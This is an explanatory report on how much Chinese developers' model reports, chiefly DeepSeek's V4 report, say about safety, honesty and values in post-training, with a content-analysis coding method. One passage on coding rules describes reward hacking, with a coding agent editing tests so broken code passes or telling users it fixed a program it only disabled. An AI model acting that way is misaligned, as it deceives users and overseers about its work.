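# How much Chinese AI developers' model reports say about safety, honesty and values

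## What model reports are and what their post-training sections describe

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually publish documents about their models, the longest of which is the technical report, a paper on how the developer built, trained and tested a model. Part of the report covers post-training, which is all the training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. Post-training produces most of the behavior users notice, such as whether the model works through a mathematics problem in steps, keeps to a requested format, operates other software, refuses to help with a poison, or responds "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Developers choose how much to write about each of these behaviors, and readers can measure how much they wrote.

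Five Chinese developers publish such reports. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that came out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing subsidiary of the publicly traded Alibaba Group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is a startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent; Bloomberg put its valuation at about $50 billion in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Tsinghua University spin-off that makes the GLM models. MiniMax is a startup that names its models after itself. The five developers' newest models score close to the best American ones on public benchmarks, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or beat Anthropic's flagship at its release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026).

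All five have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), points out that people can run such a model outside the developer's own app and modify it as they like. This makes post-training more important for open-weight models. A company that serves a model only through its own website can put filters around it, but a download does not include those filters, so any caution an open-weight model has when it is downloaded comes from its training.

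### Four kinds of document

| Document | Author | Main readers | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The team that built the model | Researchers and engineers | Architecture, training methods, benchmark results |
| Model card | Whoever publishes the model | Engineers choosing a model to build on | Intended uses, limits, test results |
| System card | The developer | Customers, safety researchers, officials, press | Risks, safety tests, safeguards |
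| Launch post | The company | Customers and press | Availability, headline scores, demonstrations |

For a major open-weight release, each of the five developers typically publishes a launch post, a model card beside the weights, and a technical report. The report can come later, so anyone judging a model on launch day is usually relying on the launch post. Moonshot AI's launch post *Kimi K3* (2026), published in mid-July, covered where the model was available and how it scored, and left the details of architecture, training and evaluation to a later technical report. Moonshot published that report on GitHub when it released the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Meinhardt and colleagues found that the delay between launch and report was two days for DeepSeek's R1, a week and a half for Z.ai's GLM-4.5, two weeks for Alibaba's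 Qwen3, and two and a half weeks for Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025).

Model cards are older and more standardized. Researchers at Google proposed them in 2019, with sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations", and the model-sharing site Hugging Face made them common. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten cards with the documentation called for in 26 sets of ethics guidelines. All ten cards covered the quality of the data, training process or results, but descriptions of measures for security, safety or privacy were rare. Puhlfürß et al. suggest that the original template may be partly responsible, since it introduced ethics as a vague heading at the end. Ten cards is a small sample, and none came from the five developers covered in this report.

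System cards come mostly from American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards, model cards or safety reports for some of their major launches, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. When Chinese developers publish safety results, they tend to include them in another document. Meinhardt and colleagues note a section on safety evaluations in *Kimi K2*, and a 12-page safety report attached to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which came out well after the original. DeepSeek also has a public document, not tied to any one release, on how its models work and how it trains them.

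Of these documents, the technical report is the one that normally explains post-training step by step, so it is the natural place to look for how a model learned to refuse requests or tell the truth.

### Post-training, step by step

Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger version of its V4 model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. It may answer a question or produce more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web. It also has no settled tendency to decline a request for a nerve-agent recipe.

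The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) sorts its examples into general chat, reasoning, and coding and agent work (an agent here is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps). Some of the agent examples contain mistakes. The team leaves the mistakes in but doesn't train the model to reproduce them, so that it learns to recover from errors without learning to make them.

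The simplest way to teach harmlessness is to include example refusals at this stage. Developers can teach honesty the same way, with examples where the right answer is "I don't know". A report might describe the refusal data like this: "We added 30,000 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a safer alternative." (I invented this sentence and the samples below to show the form.) None of Z.ai's three categories is named for refusals, though the general chat category could include some without the report mentioning them.

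Examples only go so far, because many requests have no single right answer. The traditional remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. In the standard version, if the scores of answers A and B are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

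$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and if one leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. The developer then has the main model write many answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

What the model learns at this step depends on how the annotators choose between answers. The reward model will learn to score honest answers higher if the annotators' instructions rank a true answer above a flattering one, but it will learn to favor confident prose if that is simply what the annotators like. A report could describe the instructions in one line, such as "Annotators judged each pair for harmlessness first and helpfulness second." It could also mention only "human preference data", from which a reader learns almost nothing about values.

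Some tasks need no human judge. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a piece of code against tests. A common method for these is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *GLM-5* sets out in full. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, each answer $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and the training signal for that answer is its advantage over the group:

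$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In its reasoning stage, Z.ai uses groups of 32 answers and gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. If 8 of the 32 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of roughly 1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. If all 32 are right, or all wrong, the problem provides no training signal. This is one reason to filter problems by difficulty. For mathematics and science, the team kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could.

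The scoring in this kind of training affects honesty, even though the training looks neutral on values. Under a 1-or-0 reward, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. A developer who wanted the model to admit uncertainty could score wrong answers below "I don't know" and report this in one sentence. Training on checkable tasks can also address harmlessness, particularly for agents, for example by deducting reward when an agent changes files outside its task.

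Rubrics extend automatic scoring to work that no program can check, such as an essay or a piece of advice. Someone writes a list of criteria, and a model grades each answer against it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with rubric-guided training, in which the same network writes and grades the answers, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. DeepSeek claims that this gives robust scores with little human annotation, but the passage includes no figures to support the claim.

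A rubric is probably the easiest place to put a value, since a criterion is just a sentence, such as "The answer does not present a guess as a fact." DeepSeek's post-training section describes how the grading works but doesn't disclose any of the criteria. This omission matters more than it would have under the older method, because with fewer human annotators involved, more depends on what the rubrics contain.

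Distillation is the last of the common steps. A developer trains several specialist models, say one for mathematics and another for programming, and then trains a single student to behave like each specialist on that specialist's subject. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for V4. The student writes its own answers, each teacher computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teachers'. The quantity to minimize is

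$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher number $i$, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from that teacher's, and $w_i$ is the weight the developer gives that teacher. One teacher could be a model trained to handle dangerous requests, in which case a report might name it and give its weight. DeepSeek's team gives mathematics and programming as its examples of teachers' fields and otherwise refers to "various domains".

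Distillation can also mean training on the answers of another company's model, which might pass on values as well as skills. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, as NDTV Profit reports. A model trained on such exchanges could pick up some of Claude's refusals and manner even if its own developer wrote no safety examples. Readers couldn't tell whether this had happened from a technical report that doesn't say where the training answers came from.

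Developers run red-team tests alongside all of these steps, with people or programs trying to trick a model into harmful behaviour. The tests don't train the model, but a developer can turn the failures into new training examples. DeepSeek states in its general document that it runs safety evaluations and red-team tests and uses specialized data to bring its models closer to human values, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). That is a claim, whereas a result would be more like "The model complied with 4% of 2,000 jailbreak prompts, down from 19% before the final round." The research firm SemiAnalysis made the same distinction in its survey of Chinese releases, counting specific results for a named model and leaving out general statements about safety training, as The Indian Express explains.

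### How the headings follow the training

Technical reports tend to describe these steps in the order the developer carried them out. The post-training chapter of *GLM-5*, for example, starts with supervised fine-tuning and then covers three rounds of reinforcement learning: one for reasoning, one for agentic tasks, and a general round that covers, among other things, factual accuracy and tone. Next comes "cross-stage distillation". Training a model for one purpose after another tends to weaken skills it learned earlier, so the team uses the finished models from previous stages as teachers to restore them. (The introduction describes this as happening throughout the process, while the chapter calls it the final stage.) The chapter ends with a description of the software that runs the training.

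Other developers arrange the work differently. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* describes a large effort to synthesize agentic data, followed by a joint reinforcement learning stage. For V4, DeepSeek trained its specialist models separately and replaced its earlier mixed round of reinforcement learning with distillation. The arrangement affects where a reader should look for text on honesty or harmlessness. Such text would most naturally fall under general reinforcement learning in Z.ai's scheme, but in DeepSeek's it could belong to any specialist, or to none.

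The headings also don't match purposes neatly. Z.ai's report describes its agentic round in a few paragraphs of the post-training chapter and then in most of a separate chapter on "agentic engineering". Much of the text in both reports describes infrastructure that could serve any purpose. DeepSeek's post-training section, for example, includes a long account of a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once. Such passages reduce the share of the text given to everything else, including safety.

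The word "alignment" can also be misleading. In AI safety, it usually means making a system act as people intend. But Z.ai's team uses "human-style alignment" for its general round, which partly trains the model to write less like a machine. DeepSeek's team describes a student model "aligning with the mathematics expert", meaning that the student's output probabilities come to match the expert's. A word search would count both passages as being about safety, so a fair count has to classify each passage by its purpose.

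The remaining questions are how much of the post-training text concerns harmlessness, honesty and values, compared with format, reasoning and agentic skill, and what readers can infer from that amount about how developers train their models. A developer can train thousands of refusals into a model and, for legal or commercial reasons, never mention them. It can also write a polished paragraph about values that had little effect on the model's weights.

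## How the share of safety and values text is counted

Content analysis is the standard method in the social sciences for measuring what a body of text is about. Its first users, in the late 19th century, measured how much column space newspapers gave each subject. An analyst now chooses a set of documents, a unit to classify (a word, a sentence or a paragraph), a list of categories, and a coding rule that assigns each unit to a category. A second person then applies the rule to the same text without seeing the first person's results. This reliability test shows how much the results depend on who did the reading. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, treat it as central to the method.

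Accounting researchers have used content analysis for decades to measure how much companies write in their reports about topics such as pollution and staff. Many of these studies assume that a company writes more about what it considers more important, as Unerman (2000) points out in *Methodological issues*. But length can be misleading. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) compared section lengths in model cards on Hugging Face. Among the top 1,000 cards, completed training sections averaged 168 words and completed environmental-impact sections averaged 68. Across the full collection of 32,111 cards, however, software appeared to have generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections, so even the shorter average probably overstates how much attention developers paid to environmental impact.

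### The coding rule

The count covers the parts of the five developers' technical reports that describe the released model's post-training, including tables and captions. It leaves out references, appendices and evaluation sections. The unit is the paragraph, measured in characters.

Every paragraph goes to the category of its stated purpose, which is the purpose the developer gives for the work in that paragraph. If a paragraph has two purposes, the coder splits it by sentence. There are seven categories:

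| Category | Passages on |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness text | Refusing or safely answering harmful requests, resisting manipulation, limiting dangerous capabilities |
| Honesty text | Truthfulness, invented facts, admitting uncertainty, flattery, deceiving users |
| Values text | The principles, character, fairness, or political and cultural norms the model should follow |
| Format text | Output format, style, length, language consistency, following explicit instructions |
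| Reasoning text | Mathematics, science, logic, competition-style coding |
| Agentic text | Tool use, search, software engineering, other tasks of many steps |
| Other text | Algorithms, infrastructure and general helpfulness that serve none of the purposes above |

Here is an invented paragraph: "We trained the model to search the web for up to 50 steps. We also deducted reward whenever it cited a page it had not opened." The first sentence is agentic text. The second is honesty text, because a model that cites an unopened page is making up its evidence.

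The rule classifies each paragraph by the purpose the developer states, because readers can't observe the effects of training from a description of it. For example, deducting marks for wrong answers in mathematics might make a model more willing to admit that it doesn't know, but if the developer presents the deduction only as a way to raise scores, the paragraph counts as reasoning text. The drawback is that the same work counts as safety text if a team calls it "safety" but not if the team calls it something else.

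A simpler method is to search for keywords. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched 500 model cards for safety-related keywords. This is quick and easy to repeat, but it can miscount words with several meanings, such as "alignment". Counting by section heading is no more reliable, because headings vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found usage information alone under 97 different section names in model documentation.

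Unerman argues that researchers can count sentences more accurately than they can measure proportions of a page, but that sentence counts are less relevant. A ten-word sentence counts the same as a sixty-word one. Character counts come close to page proportions, and a computer can produce them exactly, so most of the uncertainty lies in classifying the text.

### Text share, depth level and benchmark share

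Text share is the number of characters in one category divided by all characters in the post-training section, rounded to a whole percent or given as "under 1%". Vourvachis, in *On the use of content analysis (CA) in corporate social reporting*, distinguishes volumetric studies, which measure the amount of text as this report does, from index studies, which check whether a subject appears at all and sometimes how thoroughly it is covered. Puhlfürß and colleagues used the simplest kind of index, marking each of 43 ethical requirements as present or absent. Mamirov and colleagues added a middle step, "mentioned only", which mattered because model cards often mentioned safety evaluation without describing it in depth.

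Each subject gets a depth level of 0 if it is absent from the document, 1 if the developer only names it, 2 if the developer describes a method, and 3 if the developer gives data sizes or results. "Our model is helpful and harmless" would get a 1 for harmlessness. "We fine-tuned the model on harmful requests paired with refusals" would get a 2, and stating the number of pairs would raise it to a 3. The level is based on the whole document, including the appendices.

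Benchmark share is the number of safety and honesty tests as a percentage of all tests in the report's results tables for the released model. If a developer lists 25 tests and the only safety or honesty test measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), the benchmark share is 4%.

This report gives the measures side by side because they can disagree. A developer could write 2,000 characters about its principles without describing any training, which would earn a respectable text share but a depth level of only 1. If another included a single sentence reporting a refusal rate, it could have a text share under 1% and a depth level of 3. Mamirov and colleagues instead add everything up to a score out of 100, with four points for jailbreaks and one for refusals. That makes ranking easy, but the ranking depends on weights that other people might set differently.

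### The denominator

If a developer writes 600 characters about refusals, roughly one paragraph, the text share is 3% when measured against a post-training section of 20,000 characters and 0.5% when measured against a whole report of 120,000. Both figures are correct, so a supporter could quote 3% and a critic 0.5%.

We count safety and values text as a share of the post-training section because that is where a developer would normally explain how a model learned to refuse. If we used the whole report instead, a long chapter on chips or model architecture would make a developer appear less concerned with safety.

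The narrower denominator can still include text about infrastructure, which lowers the share. If 8,000 of the 20,000 characters describe the software that runs the training, leaving them out would raise the share from 3% to 5%. They are counted as other text because excluding them would require a further judgment about what counts as infrastructure.

Shares from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same denominator. *Content analysis in social and environmental reporting research* reviewed 251 studies from 40 years of work on company reports and found that the main concerns were the comparability and reliability of the coding schemes.

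### Hard cases

Harmlessness sometimes appears as one item in a list. In *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's team gives six criteria for labeling the data behind its reward model: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing. Each criterion has a one-sentence definition, so the coder can split the list:

- Truthfulness is honesty text.
- Harmlessness is harmlessness text.
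- Debiasing is values text, since it concerns bias over gender, race, nationality and politics.
- Conciseness is format text, since it concerns length.
- Helpfulness and relevance are other text.

The definitions of truthfulness, harmlessness and debiasing total about 400 characters. The list alone would support a depth level of 2 for harmlessness, because it explains how the criterion is used in training but includes no data sizes or results.

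If the team had put the six words into a single sentence, the coder couldn't have split it. The coder would have counted that sentence as other text, because its main purpose is to describe a reward model. Harmlessness would then have received no characters and a depth level of 1, even if the training had been identical.

Text about flattery is hard to classify because a developer can object to flattery for more than one reason. For example, a grading rubric might include the criterion "The answer does not praise the user's plan without grounds." This counts as honesty text if the developer explains that unearned praise misleads people, and as format text if the developer just wants a drier style. If there is no explanation, it counts as honesty text, since flattery is on that category's list. In each case, the surrounding account of how the rubric works counts as other text. Two careful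 coders could still disagree about how to classify a phrase like "a natural, unexaggerated tone".

A safety test in an appendix doesn't count towards the text share, because the post-training section doesn't include appendices. If the developer gives results, the depth level rises to 3. If those results are in a table for the released model, the test also counts towards the benchmark share. The same rules apply to a separate section on safety evaluations, like the one in *Kimi K2*. So a developer can have a text share of zero for harmlessness and still have tested for it.

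A measure taken only from a technical report misses any safety results that the developer published elsewhere. Unerman, who studied a century of Shell's corporate reports, similarly warned that researchers who look only at annual reports are likely to get an incomplete picture.

The most debatable case is probably reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests so that its broken program passes. Safety researchers worry about this because a system that games its score in training could do the same in use. But a developer can also treat it as an ordinary engineering fault that wasted training time, and describe the fix like any other.

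The coder counts passages like this under the skill the developer was training, so this example is agentic text, and the coder flags it as safety-relevant. But if the agent deceived users, for example by telling them it had repaired their program when it had only disabled the tests, the passage is honesty text.

This rule may undercount safety work, since closing a loophole may well make an agent safer whatever the developer calls it. But counting by effect would require the coder to judge whether each engineering fix made the model safer, which would let a coder who wanted a high or low safety share produce one. The passages are flagged so that readers who disagree can add the characters back. For example, a flagged passage of 900 characters in a section of 30,000 would add three percentage points.

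### Whether a second reader would agree

Because the coding requires so much judgment, the natural check is to have two people code the same paragraphs and compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of paragraphs on which they agree, but this is misleading when one category is rare.

Suppose two coders sort 20 paragraphs into "safety" and "not safety". They agree that 17 are "not safety" and 1 is "safety", and each labels a different one of the other 2 "safety". Their raw agreement is 18 out of 20, or 90%. A third coder who marked all 20 paragraphs "not safety" without reading them would also agree with each of the first two on 18.

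Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a measure that corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the coders, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if their labels were unrelated to the paragraphs. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

In the example, $D_o$ is 2 out of 20, or 0.10. To find $D_e$, pool the coders' 40 labels. There are 36 "not safety" labels (34 from the agreed paragraphs and 2 from the disputed ones) and 4 "safety" labels. The chance that two labels drawn from this pool will differ is

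$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 36 \times 4}{40 \times 39} \approx 0.185$$

so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.185, or about 0.46. For the sleeping coder and either colleague, it is about −0.03.

Alpha is this low because the category is rare. If the coders had agreed on 9 paragraphs of each kind and disputed 2, raw agreement would still be 90%, but alpha would be about 0.81. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8, so 0.46 would be too low even for tentative conclusions.

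Twenty paragraphs is also a small sample. If the coders had agreed that one of the two disputed paragraphs was about safety, alpha would have been 0.78. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give a larger example. Five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81.

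Hayes and Krippendorff's example is also useful for handling the depth level, because both use a four-step scale. When their observers disagreed, they were usually only one step apart. The alpha of 0.76 comes from a version that treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. When Hayes and Krippendorff treated all disagreements alike, alpha fell to 0.48.

One person made the counts in this reference, so there is no alpha score for agreement between coders. The counts are approximate, and a second reader applying the same rule would get somewhat different ones.

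Single coders aren't unusual in research on AI documentation. In each round of analysis by Puhlfürß and colleagues, one author did most of the work and a second reviewed the codes. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, used one coder to list what 240 AI projects document. After at least 14 days, they re-examined a random sample and ten projects they had marked as borderline, and refined the rules wherever the results differed. Repeating the coding can show that a coder's judgments have changed over time, but not that the coder misread a rule the same way both times. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, therefore ranks agreement between coders as stronger evidence than one coder's consistency. The counts in this report have not been repeated by the same coder or checked by a second one.

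A coder's habits probably distort comparisons between developers less than they distort the figures themselves, since a coder who readily counts passages as safety text is likely to do so for every developer. But comparisons can still be skewed, because the coder's leanings have more effect on the share of a developer that writes many borderline passages, such as those about reward hacking, than on the share of one that writes none.

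Some differences in text share are too small to interpret. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorted research papers on AI safety and ethics by subject, set a precedent by marking the shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers. The limit for text share here is three percentage points, because one 600-character paragraph changes the share by that much in a section of 20,000 characters. In shorter sections the limit should be higher. A developer at 3% is not meaningfully ahead of one at 1%, and a rise from 1% to 2% between two reports is not a trend. Rounding alone can turn 1.4% and 1.6% into 1% and 2%. A gap between 2% and 15% would remain even if several disputed paragraphs in a 20,000-character section were counted differently.

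A difference of one test in benchmark share or one step in depth level is too small to interpret. The exception is the step between depth levels 0 and 1, because any reader can search the document to check whether the developer mentions the subject at all.

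## DeepSeek's reports from 2024 to V4

*DeepSeek-V4* covers two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, which DeepSeek released as previews. The post-training section, which covers both models, runs to about eight pages and 22,500 characters and contains nothing about harmlessness, honesty or values.

| Category | Characters (approximate) | Text share | Depth level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness text | 0 | 0% | 0 |
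| Honesty text | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Values text | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Format text | 240 | 1% | 3 |
| Reasoning text | 2,000 | 9% | 3 |
| Agentic text | 6,600 | 29% | 3 |
| Other text | 13,700 | 61% | – |

One reader made these estimates. A second reader would probably move some text between the lower rows, but could change a zero only by finding a passage that belongs in that row.

### What fills the section

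Most of the other text explains how DeepSeek trained very large models at a reasonable cost. Distillation and the engineering behind it take up about 4,000 characters. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and storing every teacher's probabilities for all of them would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. For a teacher of V4-Pro's size, that state is 7,168 numbers, about one-eighteenth the number of probabilities.

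Another 2,500 characters are about storing parameters as 4-bit numbers. This saves memory, but such coarse rounding can make a model less accurate. DeepSeek rounds the parameters during post-training so that the model can adapt.

Some of the engineering affects how the model behaves. DeepSeek's computing cluster can interrupt any job at any time, including one in which the model is halfway through writing an answer for reinforcement learning. The simplest fix would be to start that answer again. But if the chance of an interruption at each token is $p$, an answer of $n$ tokens finishes without one with probability

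$$P = (1 - p)^n$$

If the chance of interruption at each token, $p$, were 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), a 1,000-token answer would finish about 90% of the time and a 20,000-token answer about 14% of the time. Because short answers would finish more often, the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek avoids this by recording each token as the model writes it and resuming from the last one after an interruption. The team explains the bias, its cause and the fix in about 1,500 characters, which would also be enough to explain how a model learned to refuse requests.

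The passage on rubrics is about 1,200 characters long and counts as other text because DeepSeek prints none of the criteria. DeepSeek does print the full instruction that V4 receives in its most thorough reasoning mode, which tells the model to take no shortcuts and to write out every step, including the ideas it rejects.

The rest of the reasoning text explains how DeepSeek gave V4 three modes, one that answers immediately and two that reason first. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with different penalties for long answers, so those with lighter penalties learned to reason for longer. The format text is two sentences about the tags that mark where the reasoning begins and ends.

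More than half of the agentic text describes DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec), the platform that runs the sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, where agents work. DSec offers four types, from a simple service that runs one function at a time to a full virtual machine with its own operating system. The rest covers the format for calling tools and how the model handles earlier reasoning. V3.2, the previous model, discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so an agent partway through a long task had to work out its place again. V4 keeps its reasoning during tool use.

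Counting DSec as agentic text affects the table more than any other coding decision. The coding rule classifies text by its stated purpose, and DeepSeek's team writes that it built DSec for agents. Counting DSec as general infrastructure would put agentic text at 12% and other text at 78%, and would leave the three safety categories at zero.

Nearly half of the section comes under the heading "Post-Training Infrastructures". Excluding that half would raise the share of reasoning text from 9% to 17%, but the shares for harmlessness, honesty and values would still be zero.

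### Words that resemble safety text

In this section, DeepSeek's team uses words that a keyword search for safety text would find, but the passages aren't about harm to anyone. The team recommends one reasoning mode for "medium-risk decisions", tells the model to test its logic against "adversarial scenarios", and calls a method of sharing memory between sandboxes "safe".

The classification of one sentence is more debatable. It describes a more strongly isolated type of sandbox that DeepSeek offers for "security-sensitive" work, and stronger isolation limits the damage a misbehaving agent can do. The coder counted the sentence as agentic text and flagged it as safety-relevant. Counting its roughly 130 characters as harmlessness text instead would give harmlessness a share of under 1%.

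The number of teachers is not evidence of unreported safety training, though one of V4's more than ten teachers could have been a safety specialist. In the report's introduction, DeepSeek's team gives mathematics, coding, agents and instruction following as examples of its specialists' fields. But DeepSeek also trained different specialists for different amounts of reasoning, and these four fields at three levels would already make twelve teachers.

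### Tests and limitations

None of the 22 tests in the V4 report's main results tables measures refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, or deception. Eleven measure knowledge and reasoning, nine measure agentic work, and two measure the handling of very long texts.

Two of the knowledge tests, SimpleQA-Verified and Chinese-SimpleQA, come close to measuring honesty because they consist of short factual questions. But DeepSeek reports only the percentage of correct answers. V4-Pro scored 58% on SimpleQA-Verified in its most thorough mode, and its score would be the same whether it invented answers to the other 42% or admitted it didn't know them. A test of factual recall counts as an honesty test here only if the developer reports wrong answers separately from admissions of not knowing. If both tests counted, the benchmark share would be 9%.

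DeepSeek also ran its own tests of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding. For office work, annotators compared V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 tasks without knowing which model had produced which work. One of their four criteria, "content quality", combined factual accuracy with logical coherence and professional tone. Honesty has a depth level of 1 because DeepSeek says it checked accuracy but gives no separate result for it.

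The closing chapter on limitations, another natural place to discuss safety, doesn't mention misuse. In it, the team acknowledges that V4's architecture is complicated and that they don't fully understand why two of their methods for stabilizing training work.

### The reports after V4

DeepSeek has since published a technical report on a newer model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The team writes that post-training used no new algorithms and followed established practice from V4, and that all the substantive changes were in the data. The team built automated systems to create tasks and environments for agents, and used more of both in reinforcement learning.

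The headings in the post-training chapter cover creating agent tasks, training on those tasks, running agents in DSec, controlling the amount of reasoning, and infrastructure. None mentions safety, honesty or values, but headings are a poor guide to what individual paragraphs cover. The shares in the table are for V4 alone.

V4.1-Flash has taken over much of V4's role. DeepSeek (2026) launched it on September 10 and announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro. From September 14, the company would send API requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. People can still download V4, but a developer who requests V4-Pro from DeepSeek may get a model with different training data.

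DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash again in October. The company attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning "based on self-feedback", according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. The article lists improvements in reasoning, coding, agent tasks, vision, speed and cost.

### R1 and its later safety report

DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, shows how much a document's date can matter. R1 is a reasoning model built on the company's V3 model from the previous month. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with two types of reward. The accuracy reward depended on whether a mathematical answer was right or a program passed its tests. The format reward encouraged the model to give a labelled description of how it had reached an answer before giving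 the solution.

Under the coding rule, a description of those rewards would count as text about reasoning and format. Neither reward depends on whether a request is dangerous or whether the model admits uncertainty. R1-Zero could still have learned some caution. Science News points out that DeepSeek had also trained the underlying V3 model in the traditional supervised way, so R1-Zero could have inherited some behavior from human feedback.

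A researcher told Scientific American that almost all research on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025).

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper that included the 12-page safety report Meinhardt and colleagues describe. Anyone measuring only the January preprint would have missed this report, even though the model it covers had been available since January.

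Media reports had suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which could have passed on some of those models' habits. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek states that it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training, and that all the data in that phase came from crawling the web. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes this statement but notes that DeepSeek still hasn't fully explained how it acquired the data for turning V3 into R1. Developers normally add examples of refusals at that stage.

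### DeepSeek's general disclosure

DeepSeek says in a public document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, that it uses specialized data to bring its models closer to human values. It divides training into pre-training and "optimization training", its term for post-training. For the second stage, it says its researchers produce question-and-answer pairs, a small portion of which may draw on user inputs.

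The claim about safety data in this second stage is one sentence of about 180 characters in a paragraph mostly about privacy. DeepSeek doesn't say how many examples there are, what they contain, or which models it trained on them. If the same sentence had appeared in V4's post-training section, the text share for harmlessness would still have been under 1%, but the depth level would have risen from 0 to 2 because DeepSeek would have described a method.

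The document has more detail on pre-training. DeepSeek uses automatic filters to remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe someone's rights. It then combines algorithms with human review to find statistical biases in the data and limit their effect on the model's values. The V4 report describes filtering web data to remove mass-produced and templated pages, which is meant to keep the model's quality from declining. Only the general document presents data filtering as a way to prevent harm.

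On honesty, DeepSeek acknowledges that its models can state things that aren't true. It lists three ways to reduce this: choosing better training data, improving "alignment strategies", and having the model retrieve documents to base its answers on. It also says it can't guarantee that its models won't invent facts, and that it displays warnings to users. It gives no results from its safety assessments or red-team tests.

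According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek presented the document as a way to help people use its models, at a time when Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry. The document covers DeepSeek's models in general, so it supports the claim that the company uses safety data but can't show how much went into V4. In the same document, DeepSeek writes that it publishes "comprehensive technical reports for each model". The V4 report has less on safety training than the general document.

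### What DeepSeek later wrote about its agents

The description of DSec, the sandbox platform, takes up about 3,800 characters of the V4 report's post-training section. The team explains how it starts sandboxes quickly, fits many of them on one machine, and records every command an agent runs. It says it keeps these records to resume interrupted work without repeating commands, trace the source of each change, and replay past sessions. The passage doesn't describe any agent misbehaving.

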